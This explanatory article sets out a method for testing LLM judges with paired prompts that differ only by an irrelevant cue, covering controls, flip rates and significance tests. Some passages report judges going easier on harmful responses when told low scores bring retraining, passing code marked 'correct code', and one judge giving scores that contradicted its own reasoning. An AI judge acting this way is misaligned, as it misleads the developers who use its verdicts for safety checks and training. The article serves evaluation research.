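# Measuring the reliability of LLM judges with paired unbiased and biased prompts

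## What the method tests and where it comes from

An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM, the kind of system behind chatbots) prompted to score an answer or choose between answers, which usually come from other models. LLM judges now do a lot of grading that people used to do, so it matters whether their grades depend on the answers or on something else in the prompt. One way to check is to have the judge grade the same answer twice, once with a plain prompt and once with the same prompt plus context that should make no difference, such as a line naming the answer's author. Since the answer is the same both times, any change in the grade is due to either the added context or chance.

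### What a judge receives and returns

Human graders handle open-ended text well, but they are slow and expensive, and they disagree with one another. Older automatic metrics such as BLEU (for translation) and ROUGE (for summaries) are cheap, but they compare a text with a fixed reference, which works badly when a good answer could take a hundred forms. You, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge*, present LLM judges as a third path, with something like a human grader's flexibility at a machine's speed and cost. They write the judge as a function:

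$$\hat{y} = J(x, C)$$

Here $x$ is the item being evaluated, $C$ is the context supplied with it (a rubric, a reference answer, worked examples) and $\hat{y}$ is the verdict. The judge's only other information is what the model learned in training. The paired method keeps $x$ the same and adds one item to $C$.

A judging prompt can be short. The sample in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) tells the model that it is an expert evaluator, asks for a rating from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity, inserts the question and the response, and requests step-by-step reasoning followed by a whole number. A judge given this prompt returns a verdict and a rationale. The verdict is the judgment itself, which can be a score, a pass or fail, or a choice between two answers. The rationale is the reasons the judge writes with its verdict, including any visible reasoning before it. Some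 experimenters omit the rationale. In *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*, Guerra, Qu and Hu (2026) told their judges to return only a rating from 1 to 5.

Scoring one answer alone, as in that sample prompt, is pointwise judging. In pairwise judging, the prompt holds two answers, labelled A and B, and the judge chooses the better one. According to *RealMath-Eval* (2026), which has judges grade students' mathematics, pairwise judging is central to collecting the preferences that developers use in training, while pointwise judging matters most when someone needs an absolute score, as in grading against a rubric or giving a student feedback. A small bias can shift a pointwise score by a single point, but it may not reverse a pairwise choice, in which case a paired test would not detect it.

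Leaderboards rank models by judges' verdicts. Guerra and colleagues note that developers also use judges to decide which models are ready to deploy, and to check for toxic or unsafe responses and for social bias. In training, the verdict can be the reward in reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model towards responses that score well, and You and colleagues add that judges filter the synthetic data used to train later models. Judges also grade AI agents, sometimes by evaluating the whole log of an agent's steps. The effect of a bias depends on how the verdicts are used. If a judge favours answers that cite an authority, a leaderboard based on its verdicts would rank some models in the wrong order, and using those verdicts as a training reward would teach the next model to cite authorities.

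### The method in miniature

Here is an invented example, with scores out of 10.

| | Unbiased prompt | Biased prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Why does ice float on water? | The same |
| Answer | Water expands as it freezes, so ice is less dense than the liquid around it. | The same |
| Added sentence | None | A twelve-year-old wrote this answer. |
| Score | 8 | 6 |
| Rationale | Correct and clear. It could say why water expands. | The basic idea is right, but the answer is superficial and never explains why water expands. |

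The added sentence is called the cue. The prompt with the cue is the biased prompt, and the prompt without it is the unbiased prompt, though the judge may still be biased under it. The cue lowered this answer's score by two points. The judge mentions the same omission in both rationales, as a suggestion for improvement in one and as a failing in the other, and does not mention the child in either. Someone who read only the second rationale would find nothing odd about it.

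All of this assumes that the author's age should not affect the score. If the instructions had asked the judge to grade the answer by the standard expected of a child, the added sentence would have been relevant and a different score might have been appropriate. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Judge Should Know What Changed* that whether a change should affect the verdict depends on the criterion. Their example is a shift in register, which is irrelevant to whether a claim fits its evidence but decisive when the criterion is tone.

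### Four properties of a judge

People who write about LLM judges use "reliable" to mean several things. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) splits reliability into four components, one of which is a kind of validity. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, use two components: whether a judge behaves consistently when its prompt is trivially reworded, and whether its assessments correspond to those of human raters. It helps to distinguish four properties when interpreting paired prompts.

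*Repeatability* means that a judge gives the same verdict whenever it gets the same prompt. If it scores the answer about ice 8 on one run and 6 on the next with the same prompt, it lacks repeatability. This happens because language models commonly choose their words with some randomness.

*Invariance* means that irrelevant context does not change the judge's answer. If a judge answers 8 every time under the plain prompt and 6 every time the prompt mentions the twelve-year-old, it is perfectly repeatable but not invariant.

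*Accuracy* means that verdicts match the truth. A judge that gives 8 to an answer saying ice floats because it is colder than water is inaccurate, even if it gives that score every time. Guerra and colleagues tested their judges on answers known to be correct. The judges gave a high rating (4 or 5) 97.5% of the time when the prompt also contained the benchmark's correct answer, and 73.3% of the time when it didn't.

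*Validity* means that the score measures what it is meant to measure. *LLJ Cards* (2026), a set of guiding questions for people who use LLM judges, borrows its definition from the social sciences, where a measurement is valid when one can meaningfully interpret the scores in terms of the concept they are supposed to assess. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) describes a study that failed this test. It was meant to count falsehoods that AI agents asserted, but its scoring counted any statement incompatible with the facts, so an agent that reported a teammate's mistake was marked as if it had made the mistake itself. A better judge would not have helped, since the labels of three capable judges reproduced the problem under the original scoring. Validity also depends on what a judge is used for, since a judge that is good enough for ranking chat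 replies may be unsuitable for translations. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) therefore calls for assessing validity in context.

The paired method tests invariance directly. What it says about the other three takes more working out.

A judge that lacks repeatability will change some verdicts between the two prompts even if the cue has no effect. In the example above, this judge might give 8 and 6 on two runs of the same prompt. An experimenter therefore also has to run the identical prompt twice and measure how often the verdict changes. This rate is the repeat baseline, and only change beyond it can be attributed to the cue.

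If every item has one correct verdict, pass or fail, then whenever the verdict changes between the two prompts, one of the two verdicts must be wrong. So if the verdict changes on 20% of items, the error rates under the two prompts add up to at least 20%, and the judge gets at least 10% of items wrong under at least one of the prompts. But a judge that never changes its verdict can still be inaccurate, as when it passes everything, including every bad answer.

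Validity is the hardest of the three to establish this way. Chen and colleagues point out that a thermometer stuck at one reading is invariant to everything. They therefore require that the verdict stay the same when an edit preserves the quality being judged, and also that it change when a small edit alters that quality. The two rates are independent. One can construct a judge with any pair of rates, so even a perfectly invariant judge may be completely insensitive to changes in quality.

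They then measured both rates for seven judges on whether a scientific claim goes further than its evidence. Human annotators decided which edits made a claim stronger or broader, for instance by dropping the "may" from "may improve performance". The researchers compared the judges at settings where each kept its verdict on at least 90% of the harmless edits. At those settings, the judges kept their verdicts on 94.5% of harmless edits but changed them on only 31.9% of the edits that should have changed them. A paired test with irrelevant cues would have produced something like the first number without revealing the second.

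### Precedents in medicine and forensic science

The idea is much older than language models. In clinical trials, the people who assess patients often do not know who got which treatment, because their expectations could bias the assessment. Guerra and colleagues cite this practice as a motive for their design, in which judges rate an answer with and without seeing what other agents said about it.

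Hiding the treatment prevents the bias, but measuring the bias requires assessing the same patients both with the treatment hidden and with it known. A Canadian trial of two treatments for multiple sclerosis did this. Noseworthy, Ebers and colleagues report in *The impact of blinding on the results* (2001, first published in 1994) that two neurologists examined every patient, one who knew the treatment and one who did not. Neither treatment did better than placebo in the blinded neurologists' assessments, but the unblinded neurologists' assessments showed an apparent benefit.

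Having blinded and unblinded assessors rate the same patients helps separate the effect of blinding from other differences between trials. Hróbjartsson's *Observer bias in randomized clinical trials with measurement scale outcomes* points out that trials described as double-blind may also have better methods and more patients. *Influence of lack of blinding on the estimation of medication-related harms* covers 858 trials in groups of similar trials and finds no difference in estimated harm according to whether the outcome assessors were blinded (a ratio of 1.00, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.94 to 1.07). This finding is about side effects, so it does not contradict the multiple sclerosis result. Assessors' expectations may matter less for side effects, but a comparison across trials is a poor way to determine that.

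A study from forensic science is closer to the paired prompt method, because the same person judged the same evidence twice. Dror, Charlton and Péron (2006), in *Contextual information renders experts vulnerable to making erroneous identifications*, tested five fingerprint experts with an average of 17 years' experience. For each expert, they retrieved from the archives a pair of prints that the expert had declared a match about five years earlier. Two other experienced examiners, who knew nothing of the study, confirmed that all five pairs matched. A colleague then gave each expert the old pair during the normal working day and said these were the prints the FBI had wrongly matched in the Madrid train bombing case. The experts were told to ignore that background and look only at the prints. One expert again judged the prints a match, three called them a definite non-match, and one found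 too little information to decide.

Four out of five is a striking result, but the experiment had no repeat baseline. The experts were not also given an old pair without the story, so we can't tell how many would have changed their minds anyway after five years. *Why Experts Make Errors* (Dror and Charlton, 2006) added this baseline, with six experts and 48 decisions in total, half of them controls with no suggestive information. The hints were also more ordinary, for example that the suspect had confessed. Six decisions changed, mostly on difficult prints: four of the 24 with a hint and two of the 24 without. Only two of the six experts were consistent throughout. The difference between hinted and control decisions is in the expected direction, but chance could easily produce it with numbers this small. The two changes among the controls matter at least as much, because without them a reader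 would have attributed all the inconsistency to context.

LLM judges suit this design better than people do. The multiple sclerosis trial had to use two different neurologists, who may have differed in ways unrelated to blinding. The fingerprint researchers had to wait years for their experts to forget. A language model keeps no memory between separate calls, so an experimenter can give the same judge the same answer under both prompts within a minute and repeat this for thousands of answers.

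Turpin and colleagues brought the paired-prompt design to language models in 2023 by adding biased contexts to reasoning tests. In 2024, *Justice or Prejudice?*, by Ye, Wang and colleagues, turned it into CALM, a general framework for testing LLM judges that compares a judge's verdict on an original prompt with its verdict on a deliberately altered one.

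## How the two prompts are built

An experimenter can attribute a change in verdict to the cue only if nothing else differs between the two prompts. Most steps in building the prompts are meant to keep everything else the same, and published experiments often fall short on at least one of them.

### From a pool of answers to two prompts

The experimenter collects the answers before any judging starts and does not change them afterwards. Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Context Over Content*, tested whether judges grow lenient when the prompt describes what low scores will do to the model under evaluation. They assembled 1,520 responses once and did not regenerate or filter any of them afterwards, so every judge saw the same texts under every prompt. Keeping the answers fixed isolates the context's effect on the ratings. Otherwise, the context could also change the answers. In a system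 of several AI agents, for example, what the other agents said may change both an agent's answer and the rating a judge gives it, according to *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*.

The choice of answers matters too, because a judge cannot become more lenient towards an answer it already passes. Gupta and colleagues included harmless refusals, subtly harmful answers and overtly harmful ones. With no cue, the judge Qwen2.5-72B rated 0% of the refusals to one set of harmful requests as unsafe, so no cue could have lowered that figure. It rated 38.7% of the subtly harmful answers as unsafe, so a cue could have moved that figure a long way in either direction. If all the answers are easy to judge, a biased judge will look steady. Knowing the correct verdict on each answer in advance also helps the experimenter tell whether a change made the judge more or less accurate.

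The rubric, the output format, the exact model version and the decoding settings stay constant across the two prompts. Decoding settings control how the model picks each word, and the main one is temperature. At temperature 0 the model always picks the word it rates most probable, and higher values add randomness. Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, set the temperature to 0 for judges of computer programs, but averaged three runs for the commercial models because their output still varied slightly. The repeat baseline is therefore still needed at temperature 0.

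The timing of requests can also matter, because providers sometimes update a model without changing its name. Gupta and colleagues sent their requests in batches, one condition and one judge at a time, so any model update between batches would look like an effect of the cue. Mixing the two prompts in random order avoids this problem without requiring more requests.

Then the experimenter writes the cue, which should carry one idea. In Gupta and colleagues' unbiased prompt, the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede the user's message) was one line, "You are a helpful AI assistant." One of their biased prompts added the heading "IMPORTANT CONTEXT", a sentence describing the evaluation as part of a safety monitoring program, and another threatening low-scoring models with retraining. They describe their manipulation as a single sentence about consequences. But the heading and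 the mention of safety could each affect a judge of safety, and comparing this prompt with the unbiased one can't separate their effects from the threat's.

The cue can go in the system prompt, in the user's message or right beside the answer. A judge may read a line in the system prompt as coming from whoever runs the evaluation, and a line beside the answer as part of the submission. *Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) found that both the wording and the position of a cue changed the size of its effect, so anyone describing an experiment needs to give the exact position. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026), which attached labels to pairs of answers, gives three different positions for them, so someone repeating the experiment would have to guess which to use. The main text puts each label directly after its answer, the printed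 template puts both labels after the second answer, and the appendix also describes the labels as coming before the answers.

A character-by-character comparison of the two prompts should show that they differ only in the cue. Stray blank lines count as a difference, because layout alone can change verdicts. Each prompt then goes to the judge in a fresh session. If both went into one conversation, the judge's context would include its first verdict when it gave the second, and it might repeat that verdict for consistency or change it because it was asked again.

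### An example pair and its controls

Here is an invented prompt for pass-or-fail grading. The answer in it is correct.

> You are marking pupils' answers to a mathematics question. Pass the answer if the result and every step are correct. Otherwise fail it. Consider nothing else.
>
> Question: A shop raises a price by 20%, then cuts the new price by 20%. How does the final price compare with the original?
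>
> Answer: It is 4% lower. The first change brings the price to 120% of the original, and cutting that by 20% leaves 96%.
>
> *(The added line, if any, goes here.)*
>
> Give your reasons in one or two sentences. Then write PASS or FAIL on its own line.

The versions differ only in the added line.

| Version | Added line |
|---|---|
| Unbiased prompt | None |
| Biased prompt | The pupil who wrote this answer came last in the class mathematics exam. |
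| Placebo | The pupil who wrote this answer recently sat the class mathematics exam. |
| Reversed cue | The pupil who wrote this answer came first in the class mathematics exam. |
| Weaker cue | The pupil who wrote this answer may have come last in the class mathematics exam. |
| Repeat | None (the unbiased prompt again) |

The instructions already mention pupils so that the added line does not reveal that a pupil wrote the answer. The cue says "came last" instead of "failed" because a judge that had just read "failed" might write FAIL through repetition. The judge gives its reasons before its verdict because a language model writes from beginning to end, so a reason that follows the verdict cannot have contributed to it. The output formats of Gupta and colleagues and of Marioriyad and colleagues put the verdict first.

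Repeating the unbiased prompt accounts for chance by supplying the repeat baseline. The *Judge Reliability Harness* of Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026), a software library for testing LLM judges, includes a test of this kind that submits duplicates of the same item and compares the scores. Some experimenters run each prompt three times and take the majority verdict, which reduces the noise. They would still need a second set of three runs with the unbiased prompt to measure how much noise remains.

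The placebo tests whether any extra sentence in that position would change the verdict. It makes the prompt longer, moves the answer further from the final instruction and draws attention to the pupil, without hinting at how good the pupil is. If the placebo lowers the pass rate as much as the cue does, the judge has a reliability problem, but the experiment has not shown a prejudice against weak pupils. Comparing the biased prompt with the placebo is therefore often more informative than comparing it with the unbiased prompt.

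A reversed cue lets the experimenter check whether the judge responds to the cue's content. A judge that fails more answers from the pupil who came last and passes more from the pupil who came first is responding to the content. If both lines make it stricter, the cause is probably something they share, such as the mention of an exam. In one prompt, Gupta and colleagues told judges that high-scoring models would reach millions of users, expecting this to make them stricter. Averaged over three judges and two safety benchmarks, the share of responses called unsafe instead fell by 3.0 percentage points, the same as under the threat of retraining. They suggest that any talk of consequences makes a judge avoid conflict. Because they had no placebo, the safety heading or the extra text could also be responsible.

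Opposite cues can have unequal effects. Moon and colleagues tested code comments that described a program's author as an expert or as a beginner. When GPT-4o judged correct Python programs, its accuracy was 84.7% with no comment, 84.6% with the expert comment and 79.6% with the beginner comment. Testing only the expert comment on these programs would have shown almost no effect.

The weaker cue helps check whether the result depends on one blunt sentence, which a judge might read as a disguised instruction to fail the answer. If the effect shrinks with softer wording but does not vanish, that explanation is much less plausible. Changing the wording without weakening it is a related check. *The human-authorship halo* (2025), a study of how labels of human and AI authorship affect literary judgments, repeated its experiment with "written by an award-winning AI" and again with the plain "AI-authored",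 and found a bias of similar size both times. Moon and colleagues drew each author comment at random from ten templates, so a single odd phrase is less likely to account for the average effect.

### Swapping labels between two answers

Another design for pairwise judging puts one label on the first answer and a different label on the second, then swaps the labels in the other prompt, so neither prompt is unlabelled. Marioriyad and colleagues did this with 100 pairs of answers to factual questions and 100 pairs of stories. One prompt attributed the first answer to a human and the second to a language model, and the other prompt reversed the attributions.

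Both prompts contain the same two labels, so they have the same length and almost the same words. That takes care of the main job of a placebo. The design also cancels out any preference the judge has for the first answer or for the better one. To see how, suppose the judge picks the first answer in $b$ percent of pairs without labels, a "human" label raises the share for the answer that carries it by $h$ points, and an "LLM" label raises it by $l$ points (either number may be negative). If these effects simply add up, then

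$$\text{human first: } b + h - l \qquad\qquad \text{LLM first: } b - h + l$$

and the difference between the two is $2(h - l)$. The starting share $b$ has dropped out, and so has any boost that an answer gets merely from having a label.

Swapping the labels measures only the difference between their effects, $h - l$. If the judge picks the first answer 60% of the time with the human label first and 40% with the LLM label first, $h - l$ is 10 points. The human label might raise an answer's chance of being picked by 10 points while the LLM label has no effect, or the LLM label might lower it by 10 points while the human label has no effect. The swap can't distinguish these two biases, but only the second would affect a pipeline that labels only the machine-written answers.

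One remedy is to add a condition without labels, as *The human-authorship halo* did. Its judges compared passages with no labels, with correct labels and with reversed labels. Without labels, the AI judges picked the AI-written text 49.4% of the time (95% confidence interval 46.5 to 52.3), so they had no clear preference for either kind of text. This baseline shows whether correct and reversed labels move the choices by equal amounts. It still does not separate $h$ from $l$, because every labelled prompt carried both labels. To separate them, the experimenter has to label one answer and put a placebo on the other, or switch to pointwise judging and score the same answer with each label in turn and with none. Marioriyad and colleagues also tried attributing an answer to "an unknown source", but this is a poor substitute for no label because it sounds faintly suspicious.

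### Changing the answer or the rubric

Many tests of LLM judges alter the answer itself. Dev and colleagues' harness adds blank lines or spaces, paraphrases the answer, and makes it longer or shorter, none of which should change the verdict. It also rewrites answers so that the correct verdict reverses, to check that the judge's verdict reverses too.

Such tests catch faults that a cue would miss, but the cause of a shift is harder to identify because the edit may have changed the quality of the answer. A paraphrase that loses a nuance, for example, deserves a lower score. Dev and colleagues had one language model write the edits and another check them, and then had people review the result. The reviewers accepted the edited essays and safety answers as they were, but they had to correct 14 of the 16 AI agent logs that the model had been asked to make worse.

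Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the expected score, on a scale from 1 to 6, to only 40% of paraphrased student essays, or four out of ten. The judge may have been sensitive to wording, or the paraphrases may have been worse than the originals. The judge may also have disagreed with the expected scores before the essays were paraphrased. The harness can't rule this out because it compares the judge's verdicts with the expected scores, not with its verdicts on the original essays.

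Computer programs allow a more controlled test because an edit can change a program's text without changing what it does. Moon and colleagues took 200 correct and 200 incorrect programs in each of five programming languages, removed all comments and then made superficial changes. When they inserted the comment "correct code", GPT-4o passed more of both the correct and incorrect Python programs, so its accuracy rose from 84.7% to 92.2% on correct programs and fell from 63.1% to 51.0% on incorrect ones. The comment comes close to a cue, but it sits inside the submission, where a judge can read it as the programmer's own claim.

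Other edits in the same study are more ambiguous. Comments that misdescribed the task cut GPT-4o's accuracy on correct Java programs from 86.5% to 59.8%. Such comments do not affect whether a program works, which was the criterion, but they would be a fault if the criterion were code quality. Replacing variable names with random strings of 24 letters lowered accuracy on incorrect Python programs from 63.1% to 55.4%. The judge may have taken the strange names for sophistication, or it may have missed the errors because the programs were harder to follow, which would reflect limited ability rather than favouritism. A cue placed beside an untouched program does not raise this second possibility in the same form, because the judge reads the same code both times.

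Li, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, kept the answer constant, as the paired method does, but changed the grading instructions. They listed the descriptions of the five scores from 5 to 1 instead of 1 to 5, or replaced the numbers with letters or Roman numerals. Reversing the list changed 20% to 24% of GPT-4o's scores, depending on the dataset, and up to 46% of the scores from Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model. The judges ran at temperature 0, but Li and colleagues don't report how often scores changed when the same prompt was repeated, so some of these changes may be noise.

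Neither prompt can be treated as the neutral one here. Ascending lists are more common than descending ones, but using one is still a choice, and on the two datasets with human scores, GPT-4o agreed slightly better with people when the list was descending. A shift between the two prompts therefore measures sensitivity to the form of the instructions and does not mean that the judge favours anyone.

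Li and colleagues also gave the judge a reference answer marked as worth 5 points, which changed about 45% of GPT-4o's scores on both datasets where they tried it. This figure is not a clean measure of bias, because the baseline prompt had no reference answer. A full-mark answer gives the judge useful information, and it generally brought GPT-4o's scores closer to human ones. When the references were worth 1 to 4 points, several judges' scores moved towards the reference's score, but the text of the reference changed along with its score. To isolate the effect of the score, an experimenter would show the same reference answer in both prompts and change only the number attached to it.

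### How the format of the verdict matters

The same irrelevant feature can affect pairwise judging much more than pointwise judging. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) took pairs of answers, rewrote the judge's less-preferred answer to sound more assertive, wordier or more flattering, and had the judge evaluate the pair again. The preference flipped in about 35% of cases when the judge compared the two answers directly and in about 9% when it scored each separately. Both formats used the same rewritten answers, so bad rewriting alone cannot explain the difference.

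Pointwise judges could still be less sensitive to everything, including real differences in quality. *The Comparative Trap* (Jeong, Park and colleagues, 2025) tests five judges on 319 pairs in which one answer follows the instruction and the other looks more impressive but does not follow it. All five were more accurate on these pairs when they scored the answers separately. GPT-3.5 chose correctly 52% of the time with separate scores and 36% with direct comparison, though GPT-4o's advantage was only two percentage points. On ordinary pairs, four of the five did better with direct comparison (GPT-4 agreed with people 68% of the time, against 55% with separate scores). Direct comparison therefore helps judges see real differences, but it also leads them to give superficial ones more weight.

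Jeong and colleagues then had the judge write about each answer in a separate call before choosing between them. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on the misleading pairs rose from 68% to 78%. When a single prompt showed both answers and asked for the same separate assessments, accuracy rose only to 69%, which suggests that seeing the answers side by side causes some of the errors. In both studies the irrelevant feature was in the answer. A label next to the answer may well have the same effect, but neither study tested that.

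Part of the difference between the formats comes from the scale. When the judges in Tripathi and colleagues' study directly compared answers of equal quality, they declared a tie in only 2% to 7% of cases, although the prompt allowed ties. When they scored the answers separately, 85% to 93% of pairs got identical scores. A judge that will not declare a tie has to pick a winner even when the answers are nearly equal, and a weak cue is enough to decide the choice. Prompts that don't allow ties, such as the one Marioriyad and colleagues used, force every judge to pick a winner.

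A coarse scale can also hide an effect. If a cue makes a judge slightly less favourable to every answer, only the borderline verdicts change on a pass-or-fail scale, and a judge that was confident about every answer would appear unaffected. If the model's developer gives access to the probabilities behind each word, the experimenter can use those instead. Tripathi and colleagues averaged the scores from 1 to 7, weighting each by the probability the model gave it, which yields a score with decimals. Gupta and colleagues name their lack of such access as a limitation, since they could count only the verdicts that changed outright.

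A program has to find the verdict in the judge's text. Gupta and colleagues' program looked for the words SAFE or UNSAFE, then for variants such as "not safe", then for a numerical score. If all of these failed, it passed the text to another language model. Each rule is sensible, but together they make what counts as a verdict depend on how the judge writes. If a cue makes a judge wordier, more of its verdicts will come from the later rules, and the rate of unsafe verdicts could shift for that reason alone. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* therefore treats parsing failures and fallback rules as part of a judge's reliability.

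Missing verdicts are a bigger problem when the prompt affects which ones are missing. Gupta and colleagues state that they recovered a verdict from all 18,240 judgments. But their full results for DeepSeek-R1 on general questions list 9 to 13 responses per cell instead of 80, and the number varies by prompt. In one of those cells, a fall from 70% to 40% is based on ten responses. Their results on the harmful requests, where they report their main effects, are nearly complete.

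A verdict that is easy to extract can also misstate what the judge concluded. Dev and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 often returned scores that did not match its own written reasoning when grading logs of AI agents, and they replaced it with another model for that benchmark. An experimenter can catch this by comparing a sample of rationales with the extracted verdicts under both prompts. Unreadable outputs need their own category, counted separately for each prompt. If 4% of the verdicts are missing under the biased prompt and none under the unbiased one, the missing verdicts could account for all of a three-point difference in pass rates.

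## How the difference is computed and tested

Once an experimenter has a verdict for every answer under both prompts, they can compute the difference mostly by counting the verdicts that changed. It is harder to work out how many would have changed without the cue.

### Counting the changes

Suppose a judge marks 200 answers as pass or fail, first under the unbiased prompt and then under a prompt with a cue that might make the judge more lenient.

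| | Biased prompt: pass | Biased prompt: fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased prompt: pass | 112 | 8 | 120 |
| Unbiased prompt: fail | 20 | 60 | 80 |
| Total | 132 | 68 | 200 |

Let $u_i$ be the verdict on answer $i$ under the unbiased prompt and $b_i$ the verdict under the biased prompt, with 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. For $N$ answers,

$$\text{gap} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(b_i - u_i) \qquad\qquad \text{flip rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}[b_i \neq u_i]$$

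where $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Here 20 fails became passes and 8 passes became fails. The gap is (20 − 8)/200, or +6 percentage points, and the flip rate is (20 + 8)/200, or 14%. Some papers report the robustness rate, which is one minus the flip rate and so 86% in this case.

A second judge might change 14 verdicts in each direction. Its flip rate would also be 14%, but its gap would be zero. We can't tell from these two numbers whether the judge is erratic and ignores the cue, or whether the cue helps some answers and hurts others.

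In pairwise judging, the experimenter can record a 1 when the judge picks the answer that the cue favours. In pointwise judging, the experimenter also needs to account for the cue's direction if cues point in different directions. For example, if half the biased prompts praise the writer and half disparage the writer, a judge that follows every cue can still have an average score change of zero unless the experimenter reverses the sign of the change for the disparaging prompts.

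### When the correct verdicts are known

If the correct verdict on each answer is known, the changes divide into harmful and helpful flips:

$$\text{harmful flip rate} = \frac{\text{right verdicts that turn wrong}}{\text{verdicts that were right at first}}$$

$$\text{helpful flip rate} = \frac{\text{wrong verdicts that turn right}}{\text{verdicts that were wrong at first}}$$

Suppose the first judge was right on 160 of the 200 answers under the unbiased prompt, and all 28 answers whose verdicts changed are bad. The 20 new passes are then harmful flips, and the 8 new fails are helpful ones. The harmful flip rate is 20/160, or 12.5%, and the helpful flip rate is 8/40, or 20%. Accuracy falls from 80% to 74%, because the number of right verdicts drops from 160 to 148. The helpful rate is higher despite there being fewer helpful flips, because it is calculated over the 40 verdicts that were initially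 wrong and the harmful rate over the 160 that were right, so comparing the rates requires the counts as well.

The same 28 changes would have raised accuracy to 86% if all those answers had been good. A cue that favours a pass pushes the judge towards the right verdict on good answers and the wrong one on bad answers, so it makes sense to report accuracy separately for the two groups. Suppose 120 of the 200 answers are good and 80 are bad, and under the unbiased prompt the judge is right about 100 of the good ones and 60 of the bad ones. With the cue, its accuracy stays at 83% on good answers but falls from 75% to 60% on bad ones.

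The same bias can raise or lower a judge's accuracy depending on whether it is added to the worse or the better answer, so testing only one placement can be misleading. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) tested typed decision models, which return a probability for each allowed verdict and write no text. These models tended to reject answers with an invented citation. The median model's accuracy therefore rose from 66% to 81% when the citation was on the worse answer, and fell to 41% when it was on the better one.

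Papers use different names for these quantities, and the same name can have several meanings. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) calls the harmful flip rate the Bias Sensitivity Rate, and Gupta and colleagues call their gap the verdict shift. "Flip rate" often refers to experiments without any cue. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) uses it for the share of repeated runs that differ from the most common verdict, while *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) uses it for the share of pairs of runs that disagree. These two figures aren't comparable: if 14% of the runs on a pass-or-fail item differ from the majority, about 24% of pairs disagree. The "self-baseline flip rate" in *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026) counts the verdicts that change when the text contains informal spelling or odd punctuation, so it isn't a repeat baseline, despite its name.

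### Testing the gap

If the cue has no effect, a verdict that changes is as likely to go from fail to pass as from pass to fail. The exact McNemar test therefore treats the 28 changed verdicts as 28 tosses of a fair coin, and gives the probability of a split at least as uneven as 20 to 8:

$$p = 2\sum_{k=0}^{8}\binom{28}{k}\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{28} \approx 0.036$$

This is significant at the usual 5% level, but not by much. An approximate 95% confidence interval for the gap is 0.9 to 11.1 points. For larger counts, Zhou and colleagues use a quicker version of the test. With $m$ changes in one direction and $n$ in the other, they compute $(|m-n|-1)^2/(m+n)$ and compare it with a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom. In the example, this gives a p-value of 0.038, close to the exact figure.

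The test does not use the 172 unchanged verdicts. Comparing 120 passes out of 200 with 132 out of 200 as if they came from different answers would give a p-value of about 0.21. Most of the variation in that comparison comes from differences in answer quality, and pairing removes that source of variation.

The test remains valid even if the judge's verdicts vary randomly. *Instability Floors* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026), a study of AI agents that make clinical decisions, shows that the test works with a single run per prompt. If each verdict has the same probability under both prompts, chance produces changes in either direction equally often. The cases must be independent of one another, and the experimenter must not have chosen them by looking at the first verdict.

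For the second judge, with 14 changes each way, the p-value is 1. This means only that there is no evidence of a net direction. Zhou and colleagues have a real case that is nearly as balanced. They tested a reward model, a language model trained to output a score, on 3,004 pairs of answers before and after adding features that should not matter. Of its verdicts, 288 turned from right to wrong and 243 from wrong to right, with a p-value of 0.056. A reward model does not sample words, so chance is an unlikely explanation for 531 changes. The additions moved many verdicts, but in both directions. (Most of these tests rewrote the answers, so some of the changes may come from the rewriting.)

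### The repeat baseline

The flip rate, unlike the gap, means little without a repeat baseline. Suppose the first judge marks the 200 answers again under the unbiased prompt, and 12 verdicts change. Its repeat baseline is then 6%, and its excess flip rate is 14% minus 6%, or 8 points. If the second judge's repeat baseline is 14%, its changes look like noise, but if that baseline is 2%, the cue is probably changing verdicts in both directions.

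In the 2024 tests by Ye and colleagues, GPT-4-Turbo changed 14.2% of its verdicts when the prompt attributed the answers to well-known models and 14.4% when the identical prompt ran twice, so noise alone could explain the first figure. It changed 36.2% when the prompt claimed that most people preferred one of the answers, which noise of that size cannot explain. Lukassen and colleagues reran most of these tests on newer judges and subtracted the repeat baseline. The median typed decision model had a higher robustness rate than the median LLM judge of 2026 in eight of eleven tests. After the subtraction it looked more robust in only three, because typed decision models almost never change a verdict by chance.

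Subtraction is only an approximation, though, and it can go badly wrong for unstable items. Let $p_0$ be the probability that an answer passes under the unbiased prompt and $p_1$ the probability under the biased prompt. The chance that one run of each gives different verdicts is $p_0(1-p_1)+p_1(1-p_0)$. Two runs of the unbiased prompt disagree with probability $2p_0(1-p_0)$, and two runs of the biased prompt with probability $2p_1(1-p_1)$. Bellibatlu and colleagues rearrange these terms to get

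$$\text{expected flip rate} = \frac{2p_0(1-p_0)+2p_1(1-p_1)}{2} + (p_1-p_0)^2$$

The expected flip rate is the average of the two repeat baselines plus the square of the cue's effect. A cue that raises the chance of a pass by 10 points therefore adds only one point to that average. If the chance rises from 50% to 60%, the expected flip rate is 50%, the same as the repeat baseline under the unbiased prompt.

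The excess can be negative even when a cue has an effect. If a cue raises the chance of a pass from 80% to 100%, two runs of the unbiased prompt disagree 32% of the time, but an unbiased and a biased run disagree only 20% of the time, because the biased verdicts no longer vary. Running both prompts twice reveals this loss of noise. A flip rate at or below the repeat baseline is therefore not evidence that a cue has no effect, and the gap is usually the better measure for a noisy judge.

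### Why temperature 0 does not remove all noise

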